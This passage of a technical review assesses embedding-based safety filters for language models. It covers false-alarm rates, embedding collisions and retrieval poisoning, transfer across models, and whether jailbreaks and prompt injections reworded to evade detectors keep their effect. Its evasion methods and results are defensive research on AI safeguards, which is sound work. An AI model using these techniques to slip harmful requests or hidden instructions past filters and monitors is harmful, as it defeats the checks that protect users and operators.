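Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid filter is more robust than the SVM. They argue that extra terms, even relevant ones, dilute a query and push it away from the tight cluster of real questions. The table supports their conclusion only for the Gemma-based model. With the other four models, the centroid filter refused fewer queries than the SVM, and with the E5 model, adding five random terms got 91% of the off-topic queries through. The strong anisotropy of some E5 models may be the reason, but one result isn't enough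 to confirm it.

A filter that refused every question would also score 100%, and the paper doesn't report how often the filters refuse new on-topic questions.

The same gap affects the language test. Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 off-topic queries into English and tested them on filters that had seen only Japanese examples. The SVM refused 97% to 100% of them and the centroid filter 79% to 100%. A model trained only on Japanese refused them all, but it would probably place any English text far from the Japanese questions, including a legitimate question about export control.

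Alanova and colleagues tested whether translated attacks get past a filter that compares text with a store of attacks. A translated attack gets through if its embedding is too far from that of the English original. On their easiest test set, translating attacks into Russian, Chinese or Arabic reduced the share caught at a 1% false positive rate from 91.9% to between 78.5% and 87.7%. Changing the test set reduced detection much more than translation did.

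### False alarms when attacks are rare

Malicious prompts make up a quarter of Ayub and Majumdar's collection and half of Reflex-Guard's. In most real services they are presumably much rarer, and this changes what a false positive rate means in practice. If a share π of all prompts is malicious, and a filter has recall R and false positive rate F, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 prompts are malicious, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5.4%, roughly the rates Ahmed and colleagues report for logistic regression. The filter catches 95 malicious prompts but also blocks about 5,395 of the 99,900 benign ones. Its precision, the share of blocked prompts that are malicious, is therefore only 1.7%. On a collection that is half malicious, the same filter would have a precision of about 95%.

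The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, with no loss of recall, for half of the blocked prompts to be malicious. None of the filters in this section comes close. The Snowflake classifier had a false positive rate of 0.24% on ToxicChat, but it caught fewer than one in five jailbreaks there.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that false alarms interrupt legitimate work, add costs and make people trust the safeguard less. An operator who gets thousands of false alarms a day will want to block less, and every way of doing that enlarges the benign region. For example, raising a store's similarity threshold from 0.66 to 0.80 shrinks the blocked neighbourhood around each known attack from 49 degrees to 37, so an attacker doesn't have to move as far to get outside it.

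The operator can also shorten the list of known attacks. On one of their English test sets, Alanova and colleagues found that cutting the list to a quarter of its size reduced the share of benign prompts blocked from 80% to 63%, while the share of attacks caught fell only from 98% to 95%. (Both false positive rates are far too high for real use.) This looks like a good trade if the benchmark represents future attacks, but the filter no longer blocks prompts for being similar to some 10,000 known attacks, which leaves more gaps for someone who looks for them.

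A false positive rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, a fine-tuned text classifier, flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of harmless outputs from an AI agent's tools in one collection and 66.9% in another. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on familiar data blocked about a third of benign prompts on security-related subjects. They trained three detectors and tried every threshold, but none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts.

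Neither study tested embedding filters. Still, an embedding mostly reflects a text's subject, so a filter that relies on it seems at least as likely to confuse a question about attacks with an attack. A company whose customers work in computer security might have to loosen its filter so much that it catches very little.

### Sending uncertain cases to a second check

Ahmed and colleagues propose using the filter's result in clear cases and sending prompts that score near the threshold to a person or to a slower language model that acts as a judge. This keeps most of the speed. If 5% of prompts go to a judge that takes 255 milliseconds, the average delay rises from 37.6 milliseconds to about 50.

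The operator could also send the judge every prompt that the filter would otherwise block. In the example with 100 malicious prompts, the judge would receive 5,490 prompts. If it blocked 95% of the malicious ones and 5% of the benign ones, it would stop about 90 attacks and 270 benign prompts, so one block in four would be correct instead of one in 58. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. In practice, the two will often wrongly flag the same benign prompts, so the improvement would be smaller.

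Escalating uncertain cases to a second check works well, but it doesn't help with texts that the filter scores as clearly safe. Most of the framed prompts in Reflex-Guard's test would have fallen into this group, with a harm probability of about 0.02, far below the threshold of 0.25. Ahmed and colleagues therefore suggest a much lower threshold for prompts whose wording resembles known framings, although they acknowledge that legitimate prompts can have the same structure.

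### From a fixed test set to a deliberate attacker

A recall of 95% means the filter caught 95% of the texts it should have caught in a fixed collection, but an attacker needs only one text that passes. A fixed filter classifies the same text the same way every time, so the attacker can reuse that text until the operator notices.

The attacker can also keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, however. Rewordings of the same request may all fail, and an attacker who sees the detector's scores can use them to guide the next rewrite.

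Benchmarks can therefore reveal a weak filter much more easily than they can confirm a strong one. A filter with an AUC of 0.615 already lets through many ordinary harmful requests, so attackers don't need to disguise theirs. But an AUC of 0.99 doesn't show how hard it is to deliberately write a harmful request that the filter misses. Ahmed and colleagues state that they didn't test an attacker who knows the embedding model or the classifier, and Shire and Kim assume an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector and never adapts a text to it.

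## Laboratory tests that place a text in a chosen region

Researchers estimate how badly an embedding model can fail by giving an attacker white-box access and measuring how close a text's vector can get to a chosen target. The most thorough experiments attack search engines and programs that compare texts, rather than safety filters. But they still test the assumption behind every embedding filter that a text's vector reflects its meaning.

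All of these attacks have the same basic form. The attacker starts with a target x, such as a search query, and looks for a text c that solves

maximise S(x, c), subject to a constraint on c

where S is the similarity score that the model gives the pair. For Song and colleagues, the constraint is that c must be unrelated to x. For Ben-Tov and Sharif, c must contain a malicious statement, word for word.

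### Unrelated texts that score as matches

Song and colleagues attacked models for four tasks. Paraphrase identification finds questions that ask the same thing, so that a website can merge them. Document retrieval ranks articles by their relevance to a query. Response suggestion picks from a list the best reply to a conversation, and extractive summarization picks the sentences that best represent an article. In all four tasks, a text wrongly scored as a match could expose users to spam.

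The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, first for collisions with no requirement to read well and then for fluent ones.

| Task | What counts as success | Unconstrained | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, Microsoft collection | Model calls the pair a paraphrase | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrases, Quora questions | Model calls the pair a paraphrase | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Document retrieval | Irrelevant article enters the top ten | 49.9% | 12.3% |
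| Response suggestion, separate vectors | Collision ranks first | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| Summarization | Collision ranks first | 99.4% | 30.4% |

On every task, the unconstrained collisions scored higher on average than the genuine matches. In the Microsoft collection, for example, real paraphrases averaged 0.87 and unconstrained collisions averaged 0.93. Fluent collisions fooled the model slightly more often than unconstrained ones there, but their average score was lower, at 0.78.

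The retrieval test was the hardest. For each of 50 topics, the search system ranked 1,000 newspaper articles, and the researchers inserted collisions into articles from the bottom hundred. The system combined a keyword score with a language model's similarity score. Because the collisions contained none of the query's words, they could raise an article's rank only through the similarity score. Half of the articles reached the top ten, and 87% reached the top hundred. With fluent collisions, 12% reached the top ten and 61% reached the top hundred. Song and colleagues suggest that fluent collisions are harder to find for these topics because the topics are short phrases with narrow meanings.

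To keep the collisions unrelated to their targets, the researchers excluded the target's content words and the words that the model rated as most similar to the target. They then checked each pair with BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token and ranges from −1 to 1. Genuine paraphrases in the Microsoft collection scored 0.66, while the different kinds of collisions scored between −0.34 and −0.12. In the other tasks, genuine matches also had positive scores and collisions had negative ones.

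The check is reasonable, but it isn't independent because BERTScore also relies on a language model's vectors. The paper reports no human ratings, and at least one of its printed collisions contains a synonym of a word in the target. "Unrelated" therefore seems accurate for the collisions as a whole, but not for every word in them.

One of the two response suggestion models works like an embedding filter, giving each text its own vector and comparing the vectors by dot product. Its failure rates of 99.8% and 86.0% are therefore the most relevant to filters. The paraphrase and retrieval models read both texts together, but the high failure rates of the paraphrase models suggest that doing so wouldn't by itself solve the problem.

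### Planting passages in a search index

In the response suggestion test, a collision had to outrank only a short list of candidates. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, the attacker's passages compete with 8.8 million others from MS MARCO, a public collection that also includes half a million real search queries. The attacker can add a few passages but can't read the collection or alter the embedding model. Each planted passage opens with a malicious statement, followed by text crafted to bring the whole passage's vector close to the average vector of the queries the attacker wants to reach. The attack succeeds on a query if at least one planted passage appears in the top ten results.

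The researchers varied how much the attacker knows about those queries. In the easiest case, the attacker knows the exact query and plants one passage for it. That passage ranked first for all 50 test queries on all nine embedding models. The malicious statement alone never reached the top ten. Adding the query's words to the statement put it in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model, so an attacker can exploit part of this weakness without access to the model's weights.

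In the second case, the attacker knows only the subject of the queries. The researchers chose eight concepts, including vaccines, mortgages and Harry Potter, gave the attacker half of the queries about each one, and tested on the other half. In the third case, the queries cover every kind of subject. The attacker sees a sample of 25,000, and the test uses about 7,000 others.

The table shows the share of test queries for which a planted passage reached the top ten. The last column shows the result when the 100 passages are replaced with vectors placed exactly where the attacker wants them, whether or not any text has those vectors.

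| Model | Similarity measure | One concept, 1 passage | One concept, 10 passages | Broad queries, 100 passages | Broad queries, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
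| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Ten passages, about one in every 880,000 in the collection, reached the top ten for most queries about a concept on six of the nine models. They reached the top hundred for nearly all of these queries on every model. Crafting one passage took up to about an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

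Similarity between the test queries and the ones the attacker saw explains only part of the attack's success. When Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the 30% of test queries least similar to the attacker's, the success rate fell from 64% to 57% for queries about iPhones and from 72% to 59% for queries about mortgages. Attacks built from queries written by a language model sometimes worked about as well as those built from real queries.

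For broad queries, the paper reports a success rate of 5% to 20% on most models, but only four of the nine models in its full results fall in that range. The two Contriever models are far above it, and three others are below 4%.

### Narrow and wide targets

The difference between one concept and all subjects follows largely from the geometry. Suppose the target is a set of queries whose vectors have length 1, and let ρ be the average cosine similarity over all pairs of them. A single vector can't be close to every query if the queries are far from each other. Its average similarity to the set is highest when it points in the same direction as the set's average vector, and that highest value is the length of the average vector:

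highest average similarity = √ρ

One well-placed passage can have an average similarity of 0.90 to a set of queries if they share a subject and ρ is 0.81. The best possible average drops to 0.20 if the queries are unrelated and ρ is 0.04, the value measured for MiniLM-L6 on Wikipedia sentences.

A more anisotropic model raises this limit but doesn't guarantee success. With ρ at 0.69, the value for unrelated Wikipedia entries in e5-base-v2, one vector can have an average similarity of up to 0.83. But genuine answers are closer to the query than that. In one E5 example from Ben-Tov and Sharif, the best genuine passage has a similarity of 0.905. On most models, a single planted passage reached the top ten for almost none of the broad queries.

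An attacker with several passages can split the queries into groups and aim one passage at each group. More varied queries require more passages. The researchers prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case, so they use an approximation. Their results with several passages may therefore slightly understate the worst case.

On MiniLM, even the ideal vectors in the table reach only 1.3% of the broad queries, so a better method of finding text would hardly help the attacker. On E5, ideal vectors reach 47.1%, compared with 9.5% for actual passages, and on Arctic they reach 81.1%, compared with 18.6%. Those two models resist broad attacks mainly because text with the right vector is hard to find, so a better search method could weaken that protection.

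A target's width also depends on the collection. With the same number of planted passages, the attack on E5 reached 45.4% of broad queries in Natural Questions, another question-answering collection, compared with 9.5% in MS MARCO. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this to harder queries in MS MARCO. Natural Questions also has only 2.7 million passages, so a planted passage has fewer competitors. Passages crafted for general queries worked especially well on finance and science collections, which is consistent with the geometry because those collections cover narrower subjects.

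### Why some models are easier to attack

The links that Ben-Tov and Sharif found between vulnerability and both the dot product and anisotropy are correlations across a small number of models.

The evidence that dot-product models are easier to attack depends heavily on the two Contriever models, which are closely related. With ten passages and one concept, the attack reached an average of 79% of queries on the four dot-product models and 52% on the five cosine models. Without the Contriever models, the dot-product average falls to 58%, and the other two, ANCE and mMPNet, were harder to attack than Arctic and E5, which use cosine similarity. The two MPNet models are better evidence because they share a pretrained base, and the attack reached 56% of queries on the dot-product version but only 27% on the cosine version. However, they also differ in other ways, including how they pool token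 vectors.

Training data may also affect how vulnerable a model is. Contriever is the only one of the nine models not trained on MS MARCO, and the researchers suggest that models are easier to attack on queries unlike their training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because Contriever-MS was trained on MS MARCO and was almost as vulnerable to attacks on one concept.

The evidence on anisotropy comes from the cosine models, where vector length can't play a part. One rough indication of crowding is the similarity between a random query and an unrelated toxic statement, which averaged 0.69 for E5, 0.40 for GTR-T5, 0.17 for Arctic, 0.02 for MiniLM and 0.00 for aMPNet. Ranked by how often one passage succeeded against a concept, the order is Arctic, E5, GTR-T5, MiniLM and aMPNet. Only Arctic is out of place, but with five models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about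 12% of the time. (The paper measures anisotropy with random pairs of texts, so this is only a cross-check.)

A better test of cause and effect is to change a model's geometry and see whether it becomes more robust. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever to spread its vectors more evenly and found no consistent gain in robustness. They conclude that average pairwise similarity is more useful as a warning sign than as something to reduce through training. This is evidence against anisotropy being the main cause, although one kind of training in one setting can't rule it out.

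Li and colleagues found that retrievers built from large language models, which are replacing older and smaller ones, resisted white-box attacks better, and that larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to be more robust. However, they tested an older attack method, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found newer models vulnerable to their own stronger one. With ten passages aimed at one concept, the attack succeeded on 43% of queries on Qwen3-Embedding and 20% on Stella, both built from language models. The newer design seems to make attacks on a whole subject harder, but it gave no protection when the attacker knew the exact query, and the planted passage then reached the top ten every time on both models.

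### Transfer to other models

A white-box result matters less to an operator who keeps the model secret, unless the crafted texts also work on models the attacker has never seen. In the older experiments, Song and colleagues tried their collisions for a BERT paraphrase model on a second BERT model trained with a different random seed, where 64.5% of the unconstrained collisions and 41.4% of the fluent ones still worked. None worked on RoBERTa, which has a different pretrained base. The two response suggestion models shared a base, and between 71% and 77% of unconstrained collisions for one also worked on the other. BERT and RoBERTa also split text into different tokens, so the failure on RoBERTa may be partly due to their different vocabularies.

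Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that their passages transferred mainly within model families, such as between the two Contriever models, between the two MPNet models, or between E5 and Arctic, a model trained on top of E5. Transfer was weakest for attacks on broad queries. Li and colleagues likewise found direct transfer largely ineffective.

In a small test, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) added passages crafted for MiniLM and general security texts to a security company's 156,777 technical documents, which the system searched with an OpenAI model. The search returned none of the passages, so the attack did not transfer. Passages crafted with the OpenAI model ranked first or second in all three scenarios tested. Both the model and the kind of document differed from those the first passages were crafted for, so it is unclear which difference made them fail.

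*TROPT* (2026) tested ten planted passages on E5 and on text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that outsiders can use only through an online interface. The success rates on held-out queries were between 72% and 76%. The attack on the OpenAI model used that model's own embeddings, so it wasn't a transfer attack. It shows that an attacker who can send texts to a model and see the vectors may not need the weights. An embedding filter usually returns only a verdict, but if it uses a commercial model, anyone can buy access to the same vectors.

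*VerTox* (2026) trained language models to write the passages, using only one fairly weak retriever as a guide, and reports that the passages transferred well to other models without any feedback from them. Against BGE-base, a stronger retriever, the three trained versions averaged 0.74 to 0.82 across eight test sets. An ordinary language model given instructions scored 0.54, and HotFlip, an older method that swaps tokens, scored 0.00. The trained models' passages also worked against Cohere's closed commercial model.

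The kind of text may explain the difference. A jumble of tokens probably exploits quirks of one model, while any good embedding model should score a natural-language passage that resembles an answer as relevant. If so, malicious text inside a convincing benign context would transfer between filters more easily than optimised nonsense. None of these retrieval studies tested this on filters.

### From reaching a query to escaping a filter

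A retrieval attacker has to bring a passage close to a query that someone else chooses. To evade a filter, an attacker has to move a malicious text out of the blocked region while preserving its intent. How similar these problems are depends on the filter's design.

Attacking retrieval and evading a filter are most alike when the filter accepts only texts close to known safe ones. Evasion is easier in one respect, because a planted passage has to score higher than almost all of 8.8 million others to be retrieved, whereas a filter's threshold doesn't depend on what else is in the store. The evader also needs to imitate only one safe text and can choose which. The closest comparison is therefore the attack on a single known query, which always succeeded, rather than the much harder attack on broad queries.

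In that experiment, the added text moved passages much closer to the target query. On MiniLM, the toxic statement alone had an average similarity of 0.016 to the query, while the full passage, which still contained the statement, averaged 0.974. On E5, the average rose from 0.685 to 0.971. The lowest final average among the five cosine models was 0.832, on Arctic. If a filter's safe texts included the target query, and it accepted anything with a similarity of at least 0.80 to a safe text, it would let a typical passage through on all five models.

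Moving a text close to an unrelated target can also get it past a filter that compares texts with a store of known attacks. In a case with MiniLM's average values, the statement lies about 89 degrees from the query and the full passage about 13 degrees from it. The passage and the statement are therefore at least 76 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity is at most about 0.24. If the store held the bare statement, a filter with a threshold of 0.80 would not recognise it inside the passage.

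The same calculation is less conclusive for E5. The statement starts about 47 degrees from the query and the passage ends about 14 degrees from it, so the two are at least 33 degrees apart. Their similarity could be as high as 0.84, which is above the threshold. Anisotropy makes it easier to bring a passage close to a safe text, but it may also leave the passage close to the original attack. The filter's operator could also have stored other attacks that lie nearer the passage.

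These tests are less informative about trained classifiers. A classifier uses a boundary instead of a list of safe texts, and no retrieval experiment shows how far a text must move to cross that boundary. The classifier could also be trained on crafted texts. The unconstrained collisions from Song and colleagues and the standard passages from Ben-Tov and Sharif read as nonsense, which a perplexity filter can look for, but both teams also crafted texts that are much harder for such a filter to catch.

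Reflex-Guard's classifier caught every harmful prompt that ended in meaningless noise, but that noise wasn't designed to move the embedding. The retrieval attacks optimise their added text to move the embedding, and that text makes up most of the passage, so it has much more influence on the average over tokens.

The biggest difference between the two problems is intent. Song and colleagues didn't try to preserve any, since their collisions only had to be unrelated to the target. Ben-Tov and Sharif preserved the malicious statement, which a person reading the passage will see first. But a jailbreak has to do more than be read, because it must make a language model carry out a request that sits beside a large amount of irrelevant text. Even for statements, retrieval wasn't always enough. In a small case study with a complete RAG application, the planted passages reached the language model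 more often than they changed its answer.

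## Tests on safety filters, and whether the malicious intent survives

Disguising an attack can help it past a filter, but it can also make the attack less effective. A test of a safety filter can therefore measure both how far detection falls when attackers disguise their texts and how well the disguised attacks still work. Many studies measure only detection. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful as soon as the detector classifies it as benign. They deliberately leave out any later harm because it depends on the language model behind the detector. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but an operator also needs to know how many attacks pass the filter and still work.

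Knowing what share of disguised attacks pass the filter and what share still work doesn't always show how many do both. If a share p pass and a share w still work, the share that do both is at least p + w − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and w. With 95% passing and 20% working, between 15% and 20% do both. With 50% passing and 50% working, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. It could be as low as 0 because the filter may block the lightly disguised texts that still work. Researchers therefore need to check each text for both.

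Measuring only an attack's effect on the language model is just as misleading. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) finds that existing filters easily detect the prompts from some attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time against a language model with no filter. The better input detectors blocked roughly 70% to 100% of attack prompts in most cases.

### Classifiers built on embeddings

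Liang and colleagues found that small additions to a text could bring classifiers built on embeddings close to chance.

This is direct evidence about embedding filters, but it comes from a narrow test. The researchers trained their own classifiers (a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network) on one public collection, JailbreakBench. They didn't test a filter that any company uses. The near-chance results come from sentence-t5-base, a fairly small and strongly anisotropic model. Classifiers that used larger embedding models often lost less accuracy.

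The paper doesn't state how many texts were in the test set, so it is hard to judge how precise the AUCs are. With 50 malicious and 50 benign texts, for example, a detector that assigns scores at random would get an AUC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests. A very large fall in AUC would still be hard to explain by chance, but smaller differences between classifiers or embedding models might be noise.

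The AUCs also measure only detection. The evidence that the attacks keep their effect consists of 12 dialogues with four chatbots, in English and Chinese. Each pairs a failed request with a successful one, but the paper reports neither success rates nor the number of failed attempts. Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently across runs, and outsiders don't know whether these chatbots used embedding filters. In one dialogue counted as a success, the chatbot still declined to describe violence in detail and offered a story outline instead, much as it had in the failed attempt.

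### Rewording that weakens the attack

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured both detection and effect on the same texts. Its detectors, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2, are fine-tuned classifiers rather than embedding filters.

The test used 91 prompt injections hidden in documents such as emails. An automated rewriter, which had access to the detectors' scores but not their weights, reworded the injections as ordinary prose. Biswas then gave the documents to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and checked whether it followed the hidden instructions. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

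| Out of 91 injections | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the detector before rewording | 54 (59.3%) | 59 (64.8%) |
| Passed the detector after rewording | 90 (98.9%) | 79 (86.8%) |
| Worked before rewording | 35 (38.5%) | 35 (38.5%) |
| Worked after rewording | 14 (15.4%) | 18 (19.8%) |
| Passed and worked after rewording | 14 (15.4%) | 15 (16.5%) |

The number of working injections differs between the detectors because Biswas selected a separate wording for each one. After rewording, the attacks kept 40% of their original success rate with the wordings chosen for Prompt Guard 2 (0.154/0.385) and 51% with those chosen for ProtectAI v2 (0.198/0.385). Measuring only detection would have shown 99% of the attacks beating Prompt Guard 2, when only 15% beat it and still worked.

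Rewording every injection may have left the attacker worse off. Both detectors were already missing most of these injections, and the ones they missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. In the larger set of 210 injections from which the 91 came, 23% passed Prompt Guard 2 and worked on the same language model without any rewording, and 29% passed ProtectAI v2 and worked. After rewording, the shares among the 91 were 15.4% and 16.5%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so some of this drop could be due to chance.

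A real attacker would reword only the injections that the filter blocks. Prompt Guard 2 blocked 37 of the 91. If 15% of those passed and worked after rewording, the attacker would gain about six successes on top of roughly 21. Against a detector that blocked all 91 originals, the same success rate would give the attacker about 14 successes instead of none, so rewording helps the attacker more when the filter blocks more of the originals.

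Biswas concludes that the rewording is most effective for the most dangerous kind of attack, where "dangerous" refers to how often the attack works, not how much harm it does. The ProtectAI v2 results fit this conclusion, but the Prompt Guard 2 results do not. The paper sorts the injections into seven categories of 13 each. The category that worked most often tries to make the model use emojis, and an attack counted as successful if an emoji appeared in the output. All 13 of these injections succeeded before rewording. After rewording, nine passed ProtectAI v2 and still worked, but only four did so with Prompt Guard 2. Injected scams did slightly better against Prompt Guard 2, with five of 13.

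A determined attacker may well keep more than 40% to 51% of the effect. Biswas calls the results a lower bound because a stronger rewriter could do better. The selection also used only the detector's score, without checking whether the instruction still worked. But the language model had no defence of its own, and one trained to ignore instructions in documents would presumably follow fewer of the reworded injections.

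*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) describes a search for prompts that evade a detector and still get a malicious response. Rewording reduced the accuracy of another ProtectAI classifier from 95.91% to 65.26%, so detection can fall sharply even when researchers require the attack to keep working. But these figures don't show what share of the reworded prompts stopped getting a malicious response.

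### Benign context and confident mistakes

Biswas also ran an experiment that helps explain why some disguises work. He surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either a coherent benign document or meaningless padding. ProtectAI v2 gave the instructions an average attack probability of 0.007 in the benign document and 0.600 in the padding. Length can't explain the difference, since it was the same in both cases. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero whatever surrounded them.

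The ProtectAI result resembles the one for Reflex-Guard, which caught harmful prompts with added noise but missed those with a benign framing. The two filters work differently, so this weakness is probably not specific to embeddings.

Sending uncertain cases to a second check would have helped little, because the detectors gave the injections they missed average attack probabilities of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Biswas treats this high confidence in wrong answers as a separate danger. The scores were low partly because the thresholds were only 0.004 for Prompt Guard 2 and 0.028 for ProtectAI v2, and any missed attack had to score below them. He acknowledges this but points out that the average scores were well below the thresholds.

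Lowering those thresholds would raise false alarm rates that were already high. At the existing settings, ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15%.

### Disguises that cost little

Other experiments suggest that evasion doesn't always weaken an attack much. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, studied what researchers call the jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that a jailbreak causes in the model that answers it. If a model has accuracy A on ordinary questions and B when the same questions come inside a jailbreak, then

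relative loss = (A − B) / A

A model that falls from 60% to 45% has a relative loss of 25%.

The Anthropic researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks, most of them in biology. For each jailbreak they kept the best result from ten ways of asking, because a real attacker would try several. The average loss in performance was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models tested, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting. Stronger models were better at understanding disguised questions. Losses tended to be larger on questions requiring several steps of reasoning than on those requiring mostly recall.

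They also tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's own classifiers, which are not embedding filters. The strongest attack evaded them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the Claude model, and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5% in relative terms. Versions of the attack that the classifier scored as less suspicious didn't reduce accuracy more. Some of the more complicated disguises evaded the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

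These results don't give the share of attacks that both pass the filter and work, because Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on the 25 harmful prompts and accuracy on the benchmarks. Multiple-choice accuracy is also only a proxy for useful help with something harmful. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that disguising an attack makes it harmless, and the paper gives developers the same advice.

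*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) measures both harmful output and evasion on the same prompts, for a detector called HiddenDetect that monitors a language model's internal activations. On Llama 2, an adaptive attacker got harmful output from 81% of prompts, and 78% of prompts both produced harmful output and went undetected. On Vicuna, both figures were 90%, so nearly every successful attack on the two models escaped detection. Both models are old, and current ones may be harder to attack.

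Biswas's injections lost much more of their effectiveness than the strongest attack on Claude did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their attack leaves the question itself unchanged, so the model can ignore the rest and answer normally. Biswas's rewriter changed the instruction, and he thinks that making it look innocuous also made it weaker. The choice of model may also explain part of the gap, since Qwen2.5-3B is far less capable than any Claude model in the test.

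An embedding filter might make it harder for an attacker to leave the request unchanged. If the filter averages over all tokens, the attacker may need to add a lot of text to outweigh the request. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks with more added tokens tended to cause larger losses in model performance, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Long additions might therefore make the model's answers worse, although probably only slightly for the most capable models. The correlation compares very different jailbreaks, so it can't show that length itself caused the losses.

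### Evading one detector but not another

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, trained a probe on activations about two thirds of the way through Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The probe detected prompts telling a customer service assistant to abandon its role, and caught all of them under five common kinds of obfuscation. The researchers then tested an adaptive attacker with white-box access to the model and the probe.

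| Share of injections caught at a 5% false positive rate | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 47.5% |
| ProtectAI text classifier | 62.5% | 60.0% |

The attack roughly halved the probe's recall but hardly affected the separate text classifier. The numbers are imprecise. All four are multiples of 1/40, so the test may have included only 40 injections. If so, the attack made the text classifier miss just one more injection.

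Wen and colleagues say that the language model still complied with the disguised injections, but they give no compliance rate. The rate matters because, in another experiment in the same paper, an addition designed to increase compliance reduced it from 28% to 10%. The probe result is therefore good evidence about detection but weak evidence about how well the attack still worked.

Each detector has its own representation of texts and its own boundary between accepted and blocked ones. A change chosen to move a text across the probe's boundary won't necessarily move it across the text classifier's. This suggests that an operator could benefit from running two filters with different representations and boundaries, and blocking whatever either one flags. In the attack on the probe, the pair would have caught between 60% and 100% of the injections. If their misses were independent, both would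 have missed 0.525 × 0.40 = 21% of the injections, so the pair would have caught 79%. The pair's false positive rate could reach 10%, though, because each detector may block a different 5% of benign texts.

The attack wasn't aimed at the text classifier, so the classifier's stable recall shows only that the attack didn't transfer, not that the classifier is robust. Biswas evaded a newer ProtectAI classifier by targeting it directly. Neither study included an attempt to evade two detectors with the same text, which an attacker facing both would have to do.

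Changing a text to fool one detector can make another more likely to flag it. Biswas used a language model as a judge and added text addressed to it. The judge then missed 31 injections it had caught before and caught 10 it had missed. On the same set of about 210 injections, the added text made Prompt Guard 2 catch 108 more and ProtectAI v2 catch 104 more, probably because it contained many words typical of injections.

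But filters can also share a weakness. Biswas tested three fine-tuned classifiers on injections that change what the model does without containing anything obviously harmful. The classifiers missed 69%, 69% and 97% of these injections, and the language model judge missed 81%. All four detectors apparently respond more to harmful wording than to the presence of a hidden instruction, so an injection in innocent wording can pass them all. Combining them would therefore probably help less than you would expect from their different designs.

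The benefit of adding a second embedding filter probably depends on how closely the two embedding models are related. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's retrieval tests, crafted passages transferred mainly within model families, so a second filter from the same family would add little protection. A filter from a different family may add more, but Liang and colleagues saw some transfer even between quite different embedding models. Two models trained on similar pairs of texts may also make the same mistake about a fluent text whose subject looks harmless.

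### The missing test on an embedding filter

No study from 2026 appears to have tested both whether a true embedding filter detects texts designed to evade it and whether those texts keep their malicious effect. Alanova and colleagues come close. They checked whether the prompts that passed their filter still worked, but those prompts were not designed to evade it. Ahmed and colleagues leave white-box and paraphrasing attacks on Reflex-Guard to future work.

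Biswas trained an embedding filter on ordinary prompts but dropped it before the main tests because it flagged nearly every document from an unfamiliar source, whether or not the document contained an injection. With a false positive rate near 100%, there was little point in testing how well attacks evaded it.

The nearest result comes from an attack on a semantic cache. In *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), the attacker plants an entry that must be similar enough to an ordinary question for the cache to return it, yet contain enough of the attacker's text to control the answer. The paper calls this an evasion–effectiveness trade-off. Entries that hid the attacker's text well enough to get past the defence rarely produced a poisoned answer, and some failed even with the defence switched off. Against an attacker who knew the question and targeted the defence directly, the defence reduced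 the attack's success rate from 0.587 to 0.087.

This trade-off depended on an additional check on the text. Poisoned and benign entries had overlapping cosine similarities above the cache's threshold, so embedding similarity alone didn't provide the protection. A filter that uses only the embedding has no such check, so attackers might have to give up much less to evade it.

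## Tests on whole systems: retrieval stores and semantic caches

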